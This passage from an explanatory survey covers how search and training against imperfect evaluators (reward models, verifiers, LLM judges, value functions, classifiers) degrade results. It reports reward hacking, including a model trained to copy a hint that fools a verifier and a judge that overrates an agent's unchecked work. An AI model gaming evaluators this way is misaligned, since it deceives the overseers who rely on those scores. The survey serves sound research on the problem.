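On this curve, drawing several times the optimal number of samples does little harm. The decline is far gentler than in the model of rare adversarial inputs, probably because Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts, whose individual curves start to decline at different points.

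A curve with two adjustable coefficients can fit many sets of points, so the researchers tested the formula on new data. They had chosen it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats). They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the gold scores accurately.

It took more search to fool larger evaluators. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the evaluator's parameter count, and β fell as evaluators grew. At least within this setup, researchers can therefore estimate, before building an evaluator of a given size, the best gold score it will reach.

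More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, evaluators of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. There was weak evidence that evaluators with the same error on held-out comparisons were about equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

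The generator's size mattered less than the researchers expected. A generator with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection. But the KL at which the gold score peaked and the gap between the evaluator's score and the gold score were almost the same for both. The researchers tried only these two sizes, so a trend could exist outside that range.

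### What the winning bad answers look like

Gao and colleagues published the samples that an evaluator with only 12 million parameters scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Samples (n) | Selected answer | Evaluator's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
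| 3,000 | A borehole for finding fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that damages passing vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The scorer picked the right answer to the riddle from 10 samples but wrong answers from 100 or more. The wrong answers are complete, confident sentences that define something. They resemble good answers to other questions, and some mention holes or water. The gold score falls and then rises again, so the smooth curve for the average doesn't describe this prompt.

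In mathematics, the wrong solutions that a scorer picks often misread the problem and then do the arithmetic correctly. In one of Cobbe and colleagues' examples, Bob spends 27,000 dollars on books for three schools, at 500 dollars per 100 books. The highest-scoring of 100 solutions from the 6-billion-parameter system divides 27,000 by 500 to get 54, treats this as the number of books, and gives each school 18 instead of 1,800. In another example, a student carries five books, and the selected solution adds up the weights of only three. Larger models made similar mistakes. The 175-billion-parameter verifier gave a high score to a solution that took 400 dollars off the price of a diamond jewel instead of a gold one.

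*LLM-as-a-Verifier* describes a subtler case, in which a judge scored two attempts by software agents to speed up a slow database query. Both attempts produced a faster query. The successful one waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results, while the failed one created a new database instead of checking its query on the real one. On a five-point scale, the judge gave both attempts the same score in 88 of 100 trials. On a finer scale, it ranked the failed attempt higher in 23 of 100 trials. In its comments, the judge mentioned the missing check but treated it as a minor flaw.

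### Limits of a gold model

The gold model also scored the pothole answer above the correct answer, a sponge, by 0.55 to 0.48. The experiment therefore counts a search that switched from the sponge to the pothole as an improvement. When the evaluator and the gold model overrate the same answer, the mistake doesn't appear in the measured curve. Shared errors are likely because both models use the GPT-3 architecture and the evaluator learned only from the gold model's labels. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not carry over to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

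Two people may also disagree about which of two responses is better, whereas the gold model always labelled the one it scored higher as better. This gave the evaluators cleaner training data than human labels would. Even unanimous human labels can differ from what people want, since people sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. This suggests that the decline could start earlier when responses are judged by how much they really benefit people.

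The gold model could also err the other way, by underrating a good but unusual answer that a strong search finds. The experiment would then record a loss that no person would notice. These cases look the same in the published curves. The curves are good evidence that an evaluator trained to imitate a standard fails in a regular way under search, but weaker evidence about how many samples are safe when people are the standard. Cobbe and colleagues also found a decline, and their result doesn't have this problem because they checked the selected solutions against known final answers.

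### Reinforcement learning against an imperfect evaluator

Gao and colleagues also trained the generator with reinforcement learning against the same evaluators. The gold score again rose and fell, but followed a different formula:

R = d(α − β log d)

Here the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula probably fails for very small d, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches 0. The decline is more gradual than with best-of-n at the same KL because log d grows much more slowly than d.

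Reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n because each update starts from the model the previous update produced. Its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while best-of-n's KL grows only with log n. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the evaluator's score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but its gold score eventually peaked higher. A penalty on KL didn't improve the gold score at any given KL and acted much like stopping early, though the researchers cautioned that this could depend on their settings.

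The formula also suggests a benefit from replacing the evaluator during training. Suppose developers divide the training into k stretches of equal d, train a new evaluator on fresh comparisons before each, and find that every stretch follows the same law. Adding up the stretches gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so each doubling of k adds the same amount, βd·log 2. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and it must break down once the stretches become too short.

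*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found similar curves for methods that have no separate reward model and instead train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The researchers trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to judge how often a model's summary beat the reference summary. The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so these data don't show which law is right. The smallest model's win rate fell almost immediately, while the largest model's fell less and, with one of the three training methods, hardly at all.

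In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026), Moya, Thornley and Lin used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to turn six digits into a 12-digit answer by replacing each digit with two others according to a table. The verifier was a fixed rule that checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning, so a model that copied the hint would pass.

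Over 20 rounds of training, the verifier's acceptance rate on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of the model's answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern.

The researchers built this setting to make exploitation easy. Before reinforcement learning, they had trained the model on examples of which 30% copied the hint, so 39% of its answers already passed the verifier despite being wrong. As in the experiments with the lone "{", the model had to produce the exploit before training could reinforce it, and here it did so often. Each run needed only 320 sampled answers. The result shows how quickly training can increase exploitation of a known flaw, but it provides little evidence about how often learned evaluators have such flaws.

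It also shows how reinforcement learning differs from search. The starting model answered correctly 30.5% of the time, and the verifier accepted 69.5% of its answers. If these rates were the same for every prompt, sampling until the verifier accepted an answer would raise accuracy to about 44%. Training against the same verifier lowered accuracy to 2.2%, because each update changed the mix of answers that the next round drew from.

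Correct and copied answers earned the same reward, but training still favored one over the other. Moya and colleagues identify two causes. First, if wrong answers make up a large share of the accepted ones, they also supply a large share of the updates, which makes them even more common. Second, an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones can favor accepted wrong answers even more. This effect can also work in the opposite direction and protect the correct answers. In simpler simulations, correctness fell throughout training when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and rose throughout when 10% were wrong.

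The verifier's records would look exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct, so no monitor that uses only those records can detect wrongly accepted answers. Extra labels make these errors detectable. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers for true correctness, about 72 per run, and used the results to push the model away from accepted errors, correctness reached 95.2%.

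### Recent results without a decline

The best recent evidence on large samples comes from Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used an existing collection of 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics and programming problems, written by several older language models. It covers 2,878 combinations of a problem and a generator. Six open reward models from the top of a public ranking scored the answers, and the researchers simulated best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. These are the accuracies for four of the reward models:

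| Reward model | All cases, n = 32 | All cases, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Average accuracy rose at every doubling of the sample for all four. The last two columns cover only the cases in which the researchers saw reward hacking, so a drop in accuracy there is expected, but the drop is large. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that the search replaced most of the right answers in this group with wrong ones.

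Nearly all of that loss came at very large n. For the largest Skywork model, accuracy in the hacking cases was still 16% at 512 samples, then fell to 11% at 4,096 and 5% at 8,192. Part of the final drop may come from the simulation. With 8,192 draws from a pool of 10,000, most simulated searches on a problem include the pool's highest-scoring answer, so one overrated answer can decide most of them.

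Yano and colleagues explain these patterns as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If both are normally distributed, the highest scores in a large sample are approximately

μ_c + σ_c·√(2 log n) for correct answers
μ_w + σ_w·√(2 log n) for wrong answers

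With few samples, the difference between the means decides the contest. With many, the larger standard deviation wins. Best-of-n therefore improves and later declines if correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. Setting the two expressions equal gives the approximate crossing point:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Because the formula contains an exponential, small differences between evaluators or tasks can move the crossing point enormously. Putting the paper's average scores for the largest Skywork model into the formula gives about 125 samples for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers on GSM8K and about 25,000 for its answers on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. For MATH answers by the older model Pythia-12B, the two standard deviations are almost equal, and the crossing point is larger than any number of samples that could be drawn. These figures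 are rough because they combine many problems and real scores aren't exactly normal. In 71% of the cases the paper counted, correct answers scored higher on average and wrong answers' scores varied more. If scores were normal, accuracy would eventually decline in all of these cases, and the rising averages suggest that in many of them it does so only beyond 8,192 samples.

Under this model, if an evaluator scores a correct answer above a wrong one more than half the time, picking from two samples is better than taking one, but this does not determine how well picking from thousands works. Accuracy can fall and then rise as samples are added if wrong answers score higher on average but correct ones vary more. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this shape "reward grokking" and lists it as one of four possibilities, along with steady improvement, a rise followed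 by a fall, and immediate decline.

### Why practical systems may not reach the decline

Many systems that select among an agent's attempts use very few samples because each attempt is long and expensive. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* tested a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash on three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench V2, using the judge to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. On the medical tasks of MedAgentBench, using it to choose among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised the rate from 70.2% to 73.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the judge chose among three attempts, each by a different model, and success rose from an average of 76.1% to 78.2%.

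Samples this small are unlikely to contain a rare adversarial input. If one attempt in 1,000 fools the judge completely, a set of five attempts will include one only 0.5% of the time. The judge's ordinary errors matter more. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1% on Terminal-Bench V2 and 84.4% on SWE-bench Verified, so the judge achieved a little over a third of the possible gain on the first and a quarter on the second. These results show that selection helps with three or five attempts, but not how well the same judge would choose among 500.

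The judge's scores were averages over eight repetitions and three criteria, such as whether the logs showed signs of failure. In a separate test, going from one repetition to 16 raised the share of pairs that the judge ranked correctly from 74.7% to 77.5%, with smaller gains at each step. Averaging reduces random variation between repetitions, but it doesn't correct errors that the judge makes every time, and a larger search can still find them.

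Developers have less reason to draw large samples from a strong generator. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) compared several evaluators with two generators. Accuracy levelled off at a small n with the stronger generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whichever evaluator was used. It kept rising with the weaker MetaMath-Mistral-7B, because a small sample often contained no correct answer. Developers still have reason to draw larger samples on problems that are hard even for the best models, such as mathematical olympiad problems.

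Better evaluators are probably part of the explanation too. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, performance declined less with larger evaluators, and in the experiments with 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, the smallest reward model lowered accuracy while the largest raised it. But size can't be the full explanation. Performance with Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter verifier declined after 400 samples, while performance with the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model kept improving on average up to 8,192. The two studies used different problems and generators, and the newer evaluator also benefited from several years of progress in training.

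A stronger evaluator doesn't always help either. Zhou, Xu and colleagues' *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-4o on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. In some cases, strong verifiers had little advantage over weak ones because neither improved much on the generator's own answers.

Real evaluators may also do better than the worst-case bound on regret, which assumes that an evaluator's errors are concentrated where a search will find them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that reward models can be imperfect without being worst-case, but it still says that best-of-n performance commonly rises and then falls as n grows.

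The type of task probably also matters. A wrong calculation or a failed command leaves evidence in the text that an evaluator can detect. Correct answers scored higher on average than wrong ones in all 18 combinations of reward model and data for which Yano and colleagues list averages. Advice, essays and research plans offer fewer such clues. Yano and colleagues studied only problems with verifiable answers and left open-ended tasks to future work, so their rising averages are weak evidence that a large search would be safe for open-ended tasks.

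## Can looking further ahead make a tree search choose worse?

Best-of-n uses the evaluator only on finished candidates. A tree search also uses it on half-written solutions or unfinished games, and the scores determine which ones to continue. The evaluator's errors can then hurt the search in two ways. The search may follow a false positive, a bad branch with a high score, and return whatever it leads to. Or it may prune every good branch because all of them score below the branches it keeps.

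The longer a solution is, the more chances a beam search has to prune every good branch. If it has a 95% chance of keeping at least one at each step, it still has one after ten steps only about 60% of the time. Best-of-n can't lose a correct solution this way because it finishes every candidate before scoring any. A better method of choosing among finished solutions can fix a wrong final choice, but only if the search has kept a correct solution to choose.

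### Pruning every correct path

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. Coverage shows whether a correct path survived the search, even if a false positive then leads the system to pick a wrong solution.

They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, to write solutions to GSM8K and to the harder competition problems in MATH. For each model they trained two kinds of evaluator. The outcome value model, a value function, learned from 50 or 100 sampled solutions per problem, labelled by their final answers. The process reward model, a process verifier, learned from a public set of step labels.

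Yu and colleagues used a beam search that generated eight possible next steps for each partial solution it kept. They compared the finished solutions with an equal number of independent samples from the same model. This comparison favors the beam search, which generates roughly eight times as much text.

On GSM8K with process reward models, guided search led independent sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. It had fallen behind by the time each method produced 16 solutions, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. With outcome value models, guided search trailed at 32 solutions by about 10 points on GSM8K and 20 on MATH, where independent sampling had caught up at four solutions. With process reward models on MATH, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions.

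The deficit was largest on the hardest problems, where search should be most useful. For DeepSeekMath with an outcome value model, it was 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and 24 on the hardest. When the researchers removed the hardest level from the training data, the deficit on those problems grew to 33 points.

In these comparisons, the coverage of guided search still rose with the number of solutions, but more slowly. When the researchers kept the number of surviving paths at eight and raised the number of candidates competing for those places, coverage did not improve, and in some cases it fell.

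To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined the failures of search guided by outcome value models. The search generated 64 candidates at each step and kept eight. They counted a partial solution as valid if at least one of four completions on GSM8K, or 16 on MATH, reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to generation if no candidate was valid at some step, and to selection if there were valid candidates but the search kept none. Selection accounted for 84% and 89% of failures on GSM8K and for 77% and 80% on MATH.

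These shares may overstate the evaluator's part in the failures. A path that succeeds once in 16 attempts counts as valid, and most selection failures happened at steps where few candidates were valid. Even a fairly good evaluator could miss those. But the result of another of their tests is harder to explain this way. They replaced the strict ranking with a random draw weighted by score, and in one version they made the weights nearly equal. This almost random choice kept at least one valid path more often than the evaluator's top eight did, by 6% on MATH and by 11% on the hardest problems when those were left out of training.

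The scores still have some value, but the eight highest-scoring partial solutions may all be versions of one idea. Keeping eight different ideas makes it more likely that at least one valid path survives. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) reports such crowding on GSM8K. In a beam search with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most pairs of continuations from the same partial solution had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical in direction. Some of this similarity is unavoidable because continuations of one arithmetic solution share most of their numbers and words. Still, when every place in the beam goes to the same idea, one ranking mistake can eliminate the correct path.

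### When the evaluator also picks the answer

Coverage is the right measure in formal theorem proving, where a proof checker can pick out the correct attempt. In most other tasks a learned evaluator has to choose, so a search with lower coverage may still give better answers if its correct solutions are easier for the evaluator to pick out.

This may explain why Snell and colleagues found nearly the opposite relation to difficulty. They compared the final-answer accuracy of beam search and best-of-n at budgets from 4 to 256 solutions. On easy questions, beam search got worse as the budget grew, but best-of-n didn't. On harder questions, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n. The base policy already answers most easy questions correctly, so search can improve little, and each extra comparison is a chance to follow a false positive. On hard questions, independent samples contain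 few correct answers, so the benefit of guidance outweighs the harm from its mistakes.

Even with stronger evaluators, tree search has not clearly beaten best-of-N sampling. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the process reward model made for it on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy, the better of two beam searches 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. At least one of eight independent solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the evaluator sometimes failed to select a correct solution when there was one.

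Cinquin and colleagues also measured how well the evaluator's score at a given step predicted whether the finished answer would be correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps before the end. Beam search uses the less reliable early scores to decide which partial solutions to discard permanently, while best-of-n needs only the scores of complete solutions.

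Fadeeva, Li and colleagues tested the same evaluator beyond mathematics in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (November 2026). A small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, wrote the solutions. One beam search ranked partial solutions by the correctness of their steps, and another by a second model's prediction of whether they would reach the right answer. Both kept five paths and tried five continuations of each.

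| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6% | 33.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% | 44.2% |
| Beam search, step correctness | 77.4% | 38.5% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Beam search, predicted outcome | 80.1% | 43.8% | 64.8% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| 25 samples, votes weighted by score | 80.5% | 43.6% | 67.0% | 49.8% | 56.2% |

Search guided by step correctness helped on mathematics but did worse than a single unselected answer on the other three benchmarks. The evaluator was trained on step labels for MATH problems. When the researchers widened the beam search, its accuracy did not fall on MATH, but it began to fall at about three paths on ScienceQA and about five on OlympiadBench.

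These results also help separate the two harms. When Fadeeva and colleagues chose the answer by a vote among the five finished solutions, instead of returning the highest-scoring one, the step-guided search's accuracy rose from 44.8% to 62.1% on ScienceQA and from 38.0% to 56.6% on the logic puzzles. The correct answers must often have survived in the beam while the search returned a higher-scoring false positive, so pruning can't explain most of the drop.

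Some of these false positives occur even when the evaluator judges every step correctly, because a step that only restates the problem is correct but useless. A search that picks the most correct-looking step can choose such steps repeatedly. The step-guided beam search wrote about 60% more text than the one guided by predicted outcomes, which fits this explanation.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tried to calculate how wide a beam should be. Suppose one candidate is correct and the other n − 1 are wrong. The correct one is better by Δ, and every score contains independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The highest-scoring wrong candidate then gets a bonus from selection of about σ·√(2 log(n − 1)). This bonus reaches Δ, and the expected scores of the two are equal, at

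n = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

If Δ is 2.33 times σ, the limit is about 16 candidates. If the two are equal, it is between two and three.

Independent, normally distributed noise doesn't usually make more search harmful. The formula predicts an eventual decline because it assumes that only one candidate is correct, no matter how many the search draws. The formula therefore suits problems where a step has one right continuation and many wrong ones, and Dalal and colleagues present it as a worst case.

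In the experiments, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions from ten subjects, using beams of one to four paths. The search scored candidates with either a process reward model or the generator's own confidence in its text. When the beam widened from one path to four, accuracy with confidence scoring stayed the same for one model and fell from 59.7% to 54.3% and from 42.4% to 38.5% for the others. With the process reward model, accuracy rose for all three, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The same search can therefore help or harm depending on the evaluator, although the standard errors were as large as 3.7 points. The beams were too narrow to test whether the process reward model would eventually fail as well.

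A very small error in the confidence score can decide which answer the search returns. In one logged decision on a biology question, a path to the wrong answer scored −3.0405 and a path to the right one scored −3.0496, so the search returned the wrong answer. In that subject, the top two candidates' scores were within 0.1 of each other in 44% of selections.

Larger models also have this problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that wider beams brought no gain even for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, and steadily lowered the accuracy of several other models. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (August 2026) still lists evaluator quality and computation as the two main bottlenecks.

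### Translations that stop too early

This problem appeared in machine translation years earlier. A neural translation model writes one word at a time and gives each possible next word a probability. A translation's score is the product of its words' probabilities, so the model is its own evaluator. Beam search looks for the translation with the highest score.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested different beam widths on eight language pairs. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Beams wider than the best width lowered translation quality in almost all cases, mainly because the translations became shorter. Older statistical systems had typically kept improving with wider beams, so the problem was the new models' scores, not beam search itself.

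Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, eliminated search errors. Adding a word can only lower a translation's score, so a program can safely abandon any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one found so far. With this rule, they found the highest-scoring German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, that translation contained no words.

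| Search | Quality (BLEU) | Best-scoring translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A model can score an empty translation above a good one because it multiplies the probabilities of the words, so the total shrinks as the translation gets longer. Suppose a model gives each word of a 40-word translation a probability of 0.7, and gives ending before the first word a probability of 1 in 10,000. The full translation has a probability of 0.7⁴⁰, or about 0.0000006, so the empty one scores more than 150 times higher. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, the empty translation scored highest for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words).

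Exact search never discards the best-scoring candidate, so pruning can't explain why it returns the empty translation. That translation is a false positive, and a narrow beam works well because it drops this candidate before it can be selected for its high score. Pruning therefore helps here, although it does harm in mathematical reasoning when it removes the correct path.

Forbidding very short outputs didn't solve the problem, because the model's highest-ranked translations were then still somewhat too short. But when the researchers fixed the length to that of the human translation on part of the test set, exact search scored 37.9 against 37.0 for the beam of 10. More search was safe once the model's error about length could no longer affect the result. Better models also made this error less often. A larger one ranked the empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences.

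Wider beams exposed a problem with copying as well as with length. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) studied outputs that copy the source sentence, which models learn to produce from faulty training data. The first copied word is unlikely, so a narrow beam drops it. A wider beam keeps it, and because the rest of the copy is then almost certain, the copy's score can overtake the real translation's. In English-to-French translation, copies rose from 2.6% of outputs with a beam of 1 to 3.5% with a beam of 20. When the researchers trained another system on data in which they had made 10% of the examples copies, quality more than halved for every search except the narrowest.

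### Look-ahead pathology in games

In minimax search, a program playing a two-player game looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backward. It gives each position the best score among its successors when the program is to move, and the worst when the opponent is. Nau (1983) recalls in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited* that around 1980 almost everyone agreed that searching deeper leads to better decisions. He had found a large class of games in which it consistently made decisions worse. Beal and Pearl analysed the same effect, now known as look-ahead pathology.

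A small calculation shows how looking further ahead can lead to worse choices. The game has two moves in every position, and each final position is a win or a loss independently of its neighbors. 62% of positions are wins for the player to move, which is the proportion that stays the same from one level to the next. The evaluator misjudges 5% of positions at every depth.

A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that are winning for the opponent. Misjudging either of them makes the lost position look won, so its chance of being misjudged nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.75%. Won positions are less likely to be misjudged, because an error often has to affect one particular successor. The increase for lost positions outweighs this, and the overall error rate grows by up to half over two moves.

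| Moves searched | Share of positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 6 | 15% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 10 | 27% |

*Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* shows that in models where deeper search chooses worse, the error tends to one half as depth increases, so the search approaches a coin toss. Full minimax searches every branch to the same depth, so pruning causes none of this harm. It happens because taking the maximum and minimum selects misjudged positions and passes their scores up the tree.

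Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, reduced decades of explanations to three factors. The pathology is strongest when positions have many possible moves, when neighboring positions differ widely in true value, and when the evaluator has only a few distinct scores. More moves give the search more errors to choose from, and an evaluator with few scores produces ties and can't show that a move is only slightly better. Nau and colleagues also found such situations in real games, including two chess endgames, a modified form of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle. *Thinking Too Much* describes the pathology as a practical problem for programs that look for a path on a map.

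### When averaging causes the error

Monte Carlo tree search averages results where minimax takes the maximum or minimum. Nguyen and Ramanujan invented a family of games to test whether Monte Carlo tree search could suffer from the same pathology.

In these critical win-loss games, every position is a win for one player or the other. If the player to move is losing, every move keeps the position lost. If the player to move is winning, one randomly selected move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. At γ = 0 no mistake is possible, and at γ = 1 every position that is winning for the player to move has exactly one winning move. A program can generate such a game as the search explores it, and can label every position with its true value without searching.

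They proved that at γ = 1 a search of N positions shows the pathology whenever the constant c that controls exploration is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), even if the evaluator is perfect. For 100 positions, this threshold is about 330, while the scores lie between −1 and 1. The bonus for rarely tried moves is then so much larger than the scores that the search explores every branch equally.

If the search explores all moves equally, a move's average score reflects the share of won positions below it, and deeper in the tree this share is nearly the same for every move. With two moves per position and γ = 1, all positions two moves deep are won if the first move was right, and half are won if it was wrong. The gap halves with each further move. Eight moves deep, the shares are 67.2% and 66.4%. As the search adds more positions at these depths, the correct scores near the top count for less in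 the average.

This part of the pathology comes from averaging, so a better evaluator would not remove it. The evaluator here is already perfect, the search hasn't pruned the good move, and minimax with the same evaluator would choose correctly at any depth.

The experiments used imperfect evaluators and more ordinary values of c. Nguyen and Ramanujan drew scores at random from the distributions of the chess program Stockfish's quick evaluations for won and lost positions. They generated 500 games for each setting and compared decisions after 10 steps of search with decisions after up to 100,000. At γ = 1, more search led to worse decisions at every exploration constant and number of moves per position they tried. At γ = 0.9 this happened mainly with many moves per position and heavy exploration, and at γ = 0.5 it hardly happened at all. Minimax also made worse decisions with more search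 from about γ = 0.7, even though the evaluator was not coarse, so misjudged positions can cause the effect without any averaging.

Such games are not far from chess, since between 40% and 50% of the sampled chess positions had an estimated critical rate above 0.9. But in the artificial games, the evaluator's error on one position was unrelated to its error on the next, and the search reached the end of the game on few branches. Both conditions make the pathology more likely than it is in chess.

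### Why search usually helps in chess and Go

Deeper search was a key reason for the success of the chess computer Deep Blue. *Research Re: search & Re-search* (2024), a thesis on game-playing programs written long before it went online, cites several studies linking deeper search with better play. The artificial games lack several features of real ones.

In real games, a deeper search finds more positions where the game ends, such as checkmates, and these have exact values. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, an older paper put online much later, ran one program with two evaluators. Deeper search led to worse moves when the evaluator recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree. This problem, called pathology, disappeared with the evaluator that recognized wins at various levels. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* summarizes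 a similar mathematical result, that a pathological game becomes normal if each position ends the game with a probability above some threshold.

Neighboring positions also resemble each other. After one chess move, nearly all the pieces are where they were, and the player who was ahead is usually still ahead. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko describe this clustering as a major feature of practical games that Beal's early model left out. They report that Nau made the pathology disappear by adding strong dependence between neighbors. Pearl partly disagreed that this similarity explains why real programs succeed. The high critical rates in chess give his doubt some support, since a single bad move can turn a won position into a lost one.

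A third explanation requires neither condition. In *Why Minimax Works*, Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005) gave positions a range of true values instead of only wins and losses, and found that the pathology disappears if errors become less likely in deeper searches. This explanation is the most useful of the three for other kinds of search because it can be checked. Looking ahead should help if the evaluator is more reliable about the positions the search reaches than about the one it starts from, as is often true when the search reaches a nearly finished proof or game. Yu and colleagues found some sign of this in mathematics: when they scored a partial solution by completing it once and giving the completed version to the same evaluator, selection improved by 1.7% on MATH and 1.8% on GSM8K.

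In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, by contrast, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added look-ahead to trained agents that played Atari games better than people, and scores fell in various games, sometimes to the level of random play. The search used an exact simulator, so every future state and reward was correct. Only the value estimate at the end of each branch came from the trained network.

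In one frame of the game Breakout, the ball was dropping and the agent needed to move left to hit it. The trained network rated left highest. With one step of look-ahead, the network gave a low value to the state after moving left, which was accurate because the agent was about to lose. It gave higher values to the states after the other moves, so the search moved right. During training, the agent had nearly always moved left in such situations and had rarely seen what followed the alternatives. Its value estimates for those states were therefore poor, and the search picked one that was too high. The original agent and its one-step look-ahead version agreed on only 18% of moves in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite.

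The drop was especially severe at depth one. A deeper search replaces more of the estimate with exact rewards, and discounting gives the remaining estimate less weight. In Breakout, the look-ahead followed a false positive and pruned nothing, as exact search does in translation.

A possible remedy is to keep the search on during training. Hallak and colleagues trained new agents from scratch this way, and in several games these agents scored higher than agents trained without the search. The value function then learns about the states the search visits, including the bad ones that a trained player avoids. Go programs since AlphaGo Zero do this on a large scale by playing against themselves with tree search and retraining the value function on the results. If the network overrates a position and the search steers into it, that position becomes a training example labeled with the game's actual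 outcome. But self-play corrects only the mistakes that come up in its games, and opponents have since beaten strong Go programs with positions that self-play seldom reaches.

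## What happens when inputs are optimized against classifiers, world models and design predictors?

Gradient and evolutionary searches can move an image, a policy or a robot design far from the examples the evaluator learned from, unless a designer limits them. By contrast, a Go program searches only positions that legal moves can reach, and best-of-n chooses only from text that the base policy might write, so each can find its evaluator's mistakes only within those limits.

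### Small changes to an image

In a gradient search that raises a classifier's score S for some category, one step is

x_new = x + η · ∇S(x)

Here x is the list of pixel values, ∇S(x) is the gradient (the effect on the score of a small change in each pixel) and η is a small step size. The calculation is the same as in training the network, except that it changes the image instead of the weights.

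Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used gradients to look for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimize ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

The changed pixels also had to stay within the valid range. The researchers found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. They altered a series of photographs so that the classifier AlexNet labelled all of them as ostriches. The typical change was 0.65% of the pixel range, too little for a person to notice.

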